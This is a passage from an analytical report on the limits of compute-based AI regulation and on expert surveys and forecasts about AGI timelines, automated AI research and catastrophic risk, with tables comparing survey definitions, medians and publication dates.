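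The estimates Ord cites suggest that 1,000 times more inference brings the same gain as 100 times more pretraining. If that holds, about 32 times more inference matches ten times more pretraining. A model trained with a tenth of the legal threshold could then perform like one at the threshold, at least on tasks where longer reasoning helps. Training compute also doesn't measure the number of copies running, which mattered in the breach of Hugging Face.

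Better algorithms also make a fixed compute threshold less effective. If they cut the compute an ability requires by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many weaker models. Slower growth in compute would make the problem worse, because models could keep improving through inference and algorithms while their training compute barely rose.

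Laws that apply when a company releases a model can also come too late, since developers use their strongest models internally first. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest stricter reporting and auditing for companies whose models are among the most capable at AI research or pass a set level of ability. This would cover gains from inference, but regulators would need access to unreleased models, as well as tests that developers couldn't easily game. Regulators could still use training compute to identify which companies to examine first.

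## What experts and forecasters expect

Surveys can show how much informed people disagree about what more compute will do, and on which points they disagree. They can't settle how more compute produces new abilities or failures, because a majority of researchers can be wrong.

### Whether scale is enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers whether "scaling up current approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely.

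The AAAI (2025) survey received 475 responses in total. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% were students. They could choose which themes to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% figure is based on only about 150 to 260 people.

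The answers also date from before 7 March 2025, when Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, described the finished report, so respondents had seen early reasoning models such as o1 at most. Models have improved greatly since then, but this doesn't prove the respondents wrong, because some may not have counted reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as current approaches. The question also doesn't separate people who think scale matters little from those who think it is necessary but not enough.

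In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 published AI researchers a similar question. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said current methods might be enough, and 19.4% said they are enough. Even if the sample was random, the 52.4% figure has a margin of error of about ten points. That figure is well below AAAI's 76%, but the two surveys' questions and samples differ too much to show that opinion has changed.

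In the same survey, 66% said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Since 52.4% said AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18% of respondents must believe both that it needs one and that it is not far off.

### Dates and definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting world events). Of those who took part, 264 had also completed the panel's first survey in 2025.

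The institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Respondents estimated the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming the panel agrees by 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

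People often quote the 2050 figure without the condition, which makes AGI sound more certain than the experts think it is. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their work.

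Survey respondents estimated when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The largest change came in 2023, when the survey expanded from two publication venues to six, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The new venues probably didn't cause that change, because researchers who published there held similar views to the others.

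Researchers gave a median of 2098 when asked instead when machines could do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the gap between the task and occupation forecasts was even larger in earlier results, at more than 69 years. The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Perhaps people think of more obstacles when they picture whole jobs. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large.

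| Survey | What has to happen | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | within three to five years |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI meets the institute's definition of AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |
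| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Different definitions of AGI explain much of this spread. A model that handles many kinds of intellectual work could meet Cybernews's definition but fail the institute's because it is weak in a few occupations. The same person could therefore say AGI already exists by one definition and is 20 years away by the other.

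However, a stricter definition doesn't always produce a later date. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work and the institute's AGI doesn't, yet the median date for the former is eight years earlier. Who was surveyed and how the questions were worded must also matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

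### Forecasts from models

Forecasters can also calculate a date from measured trends. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such a system would need. The forecast date then depends on how fast effective compute grows. The update slightly shortened the group's timelines.

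An Automated Coder is a much narrower milestone than AGI, so it could arrive soon even if the institute's date of 2050 is right. The time from there to AGI depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked for the probability that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. The estimate, presumably the superforecasters', rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

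Such progress would be three times as fast as in 2018 to 2024. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. This estimate covers only one company, but it makes 8% look low, especially since the earlier pace was faster than in most of 2018 to 2024.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. Company researchers see new models first, but they may also have more incentive to believe in them. A year later, 26.2% of respondents to a Cybernews survey thought AI could already improve itself with little human involvement,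 and another 21.4% expected this within two years.

### Whether safety will keep up

The closest evidence on whether safety will keep pace with capability is indirect. It comes from an MIT study of 272 experts in 37 countries, described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025 and saw each other's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

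When the panel assumed that cost-effective safety measures were in place, its estimated chance of catastrophe fell for every risk but stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The study's definition of catastrophe includes losses of more than $100 billion, about a tenth of what the industry spends on AI infrastructure in a year, so these figures aren't estimates of the chance of mass death.

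The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters think AI is more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. Many questions in the survey, conducted in May and June 2026, were conditional on specific scenarios for AI progress, to estimate how much rapid progress adds to the risk. These questions come closer to addressing pace, but they still don't compare the speed of safety research with that of capability research.

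In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was higher, at 18.3%, because 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, also cited by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The results are compatible, since people can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about harms they already see.

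In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents favoured more safety research, but they were divided on the pace of development. Asked which speed would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower. In the AAAI survey, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place.

Support for slowing down may have grown since. Almost 40% of Cybernews's respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These results don't prove a shift, because people who oppose a pause may still support a slowdown, but a shift would be unsurprising after the security breaches of 2026.

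### How good the forecasts have been

Experts have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system in 2026 to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark performance exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

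The institute's next forecast for time horizons also soon looked too cautious. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implied a doubling time of about seven months, the same as the old trend. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

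The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 2028. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from the May result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts' date therefore looks too late unless progress slows sharply.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI and other global risks. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

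Some forecasts of rapid AI progress have been too early. Fortune (2025) quoted Dario Amodei saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". In October 2026, only 22.3% of Cybernews's respondents thought AGI existed, even under a fairly loose definition. Amodei's forecast is hard to score because he gave an early possibility, not a firm date. The spring 2025 prediction that AI would handle most messy, hour-long tasks within a year was more specific and probably wrong.

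These errors are consistent with the gap between benchmarks and real work. Forecasters can underestimate AI's test scores and also expect it to do whole jobs sooner than it will. The experts' poor record on benchmarks is still a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than they do, but we can't say how much earlier, because nobody has a record of predicting AGI.

Delays in publication can also make opinions look more current than they are.

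| Survey | People | When they answered | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 475, probably fewer on AGI | by early March 2025 | March 2025 |
| AI Impacts | 1,580 analysed | December 2024 | September 2026 |
| Field and colleagues | 25 | August and September 2025 | March 2026 |
| MIT | 272 | late 2025 | June 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI dates | at least 264 | April and May 2026 | June 2026 |
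| Cybernews | 103 | October 2026 | autumn 2026 |

AI Impacts had the longest delay between collecting answers and publishing results, at 21 months. o1 was new when its respondents answered, and time horizons grew about 18-fold between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out seven months before the results. The median date of 2042 is therefore weak evidence of what the same researchers would say now.
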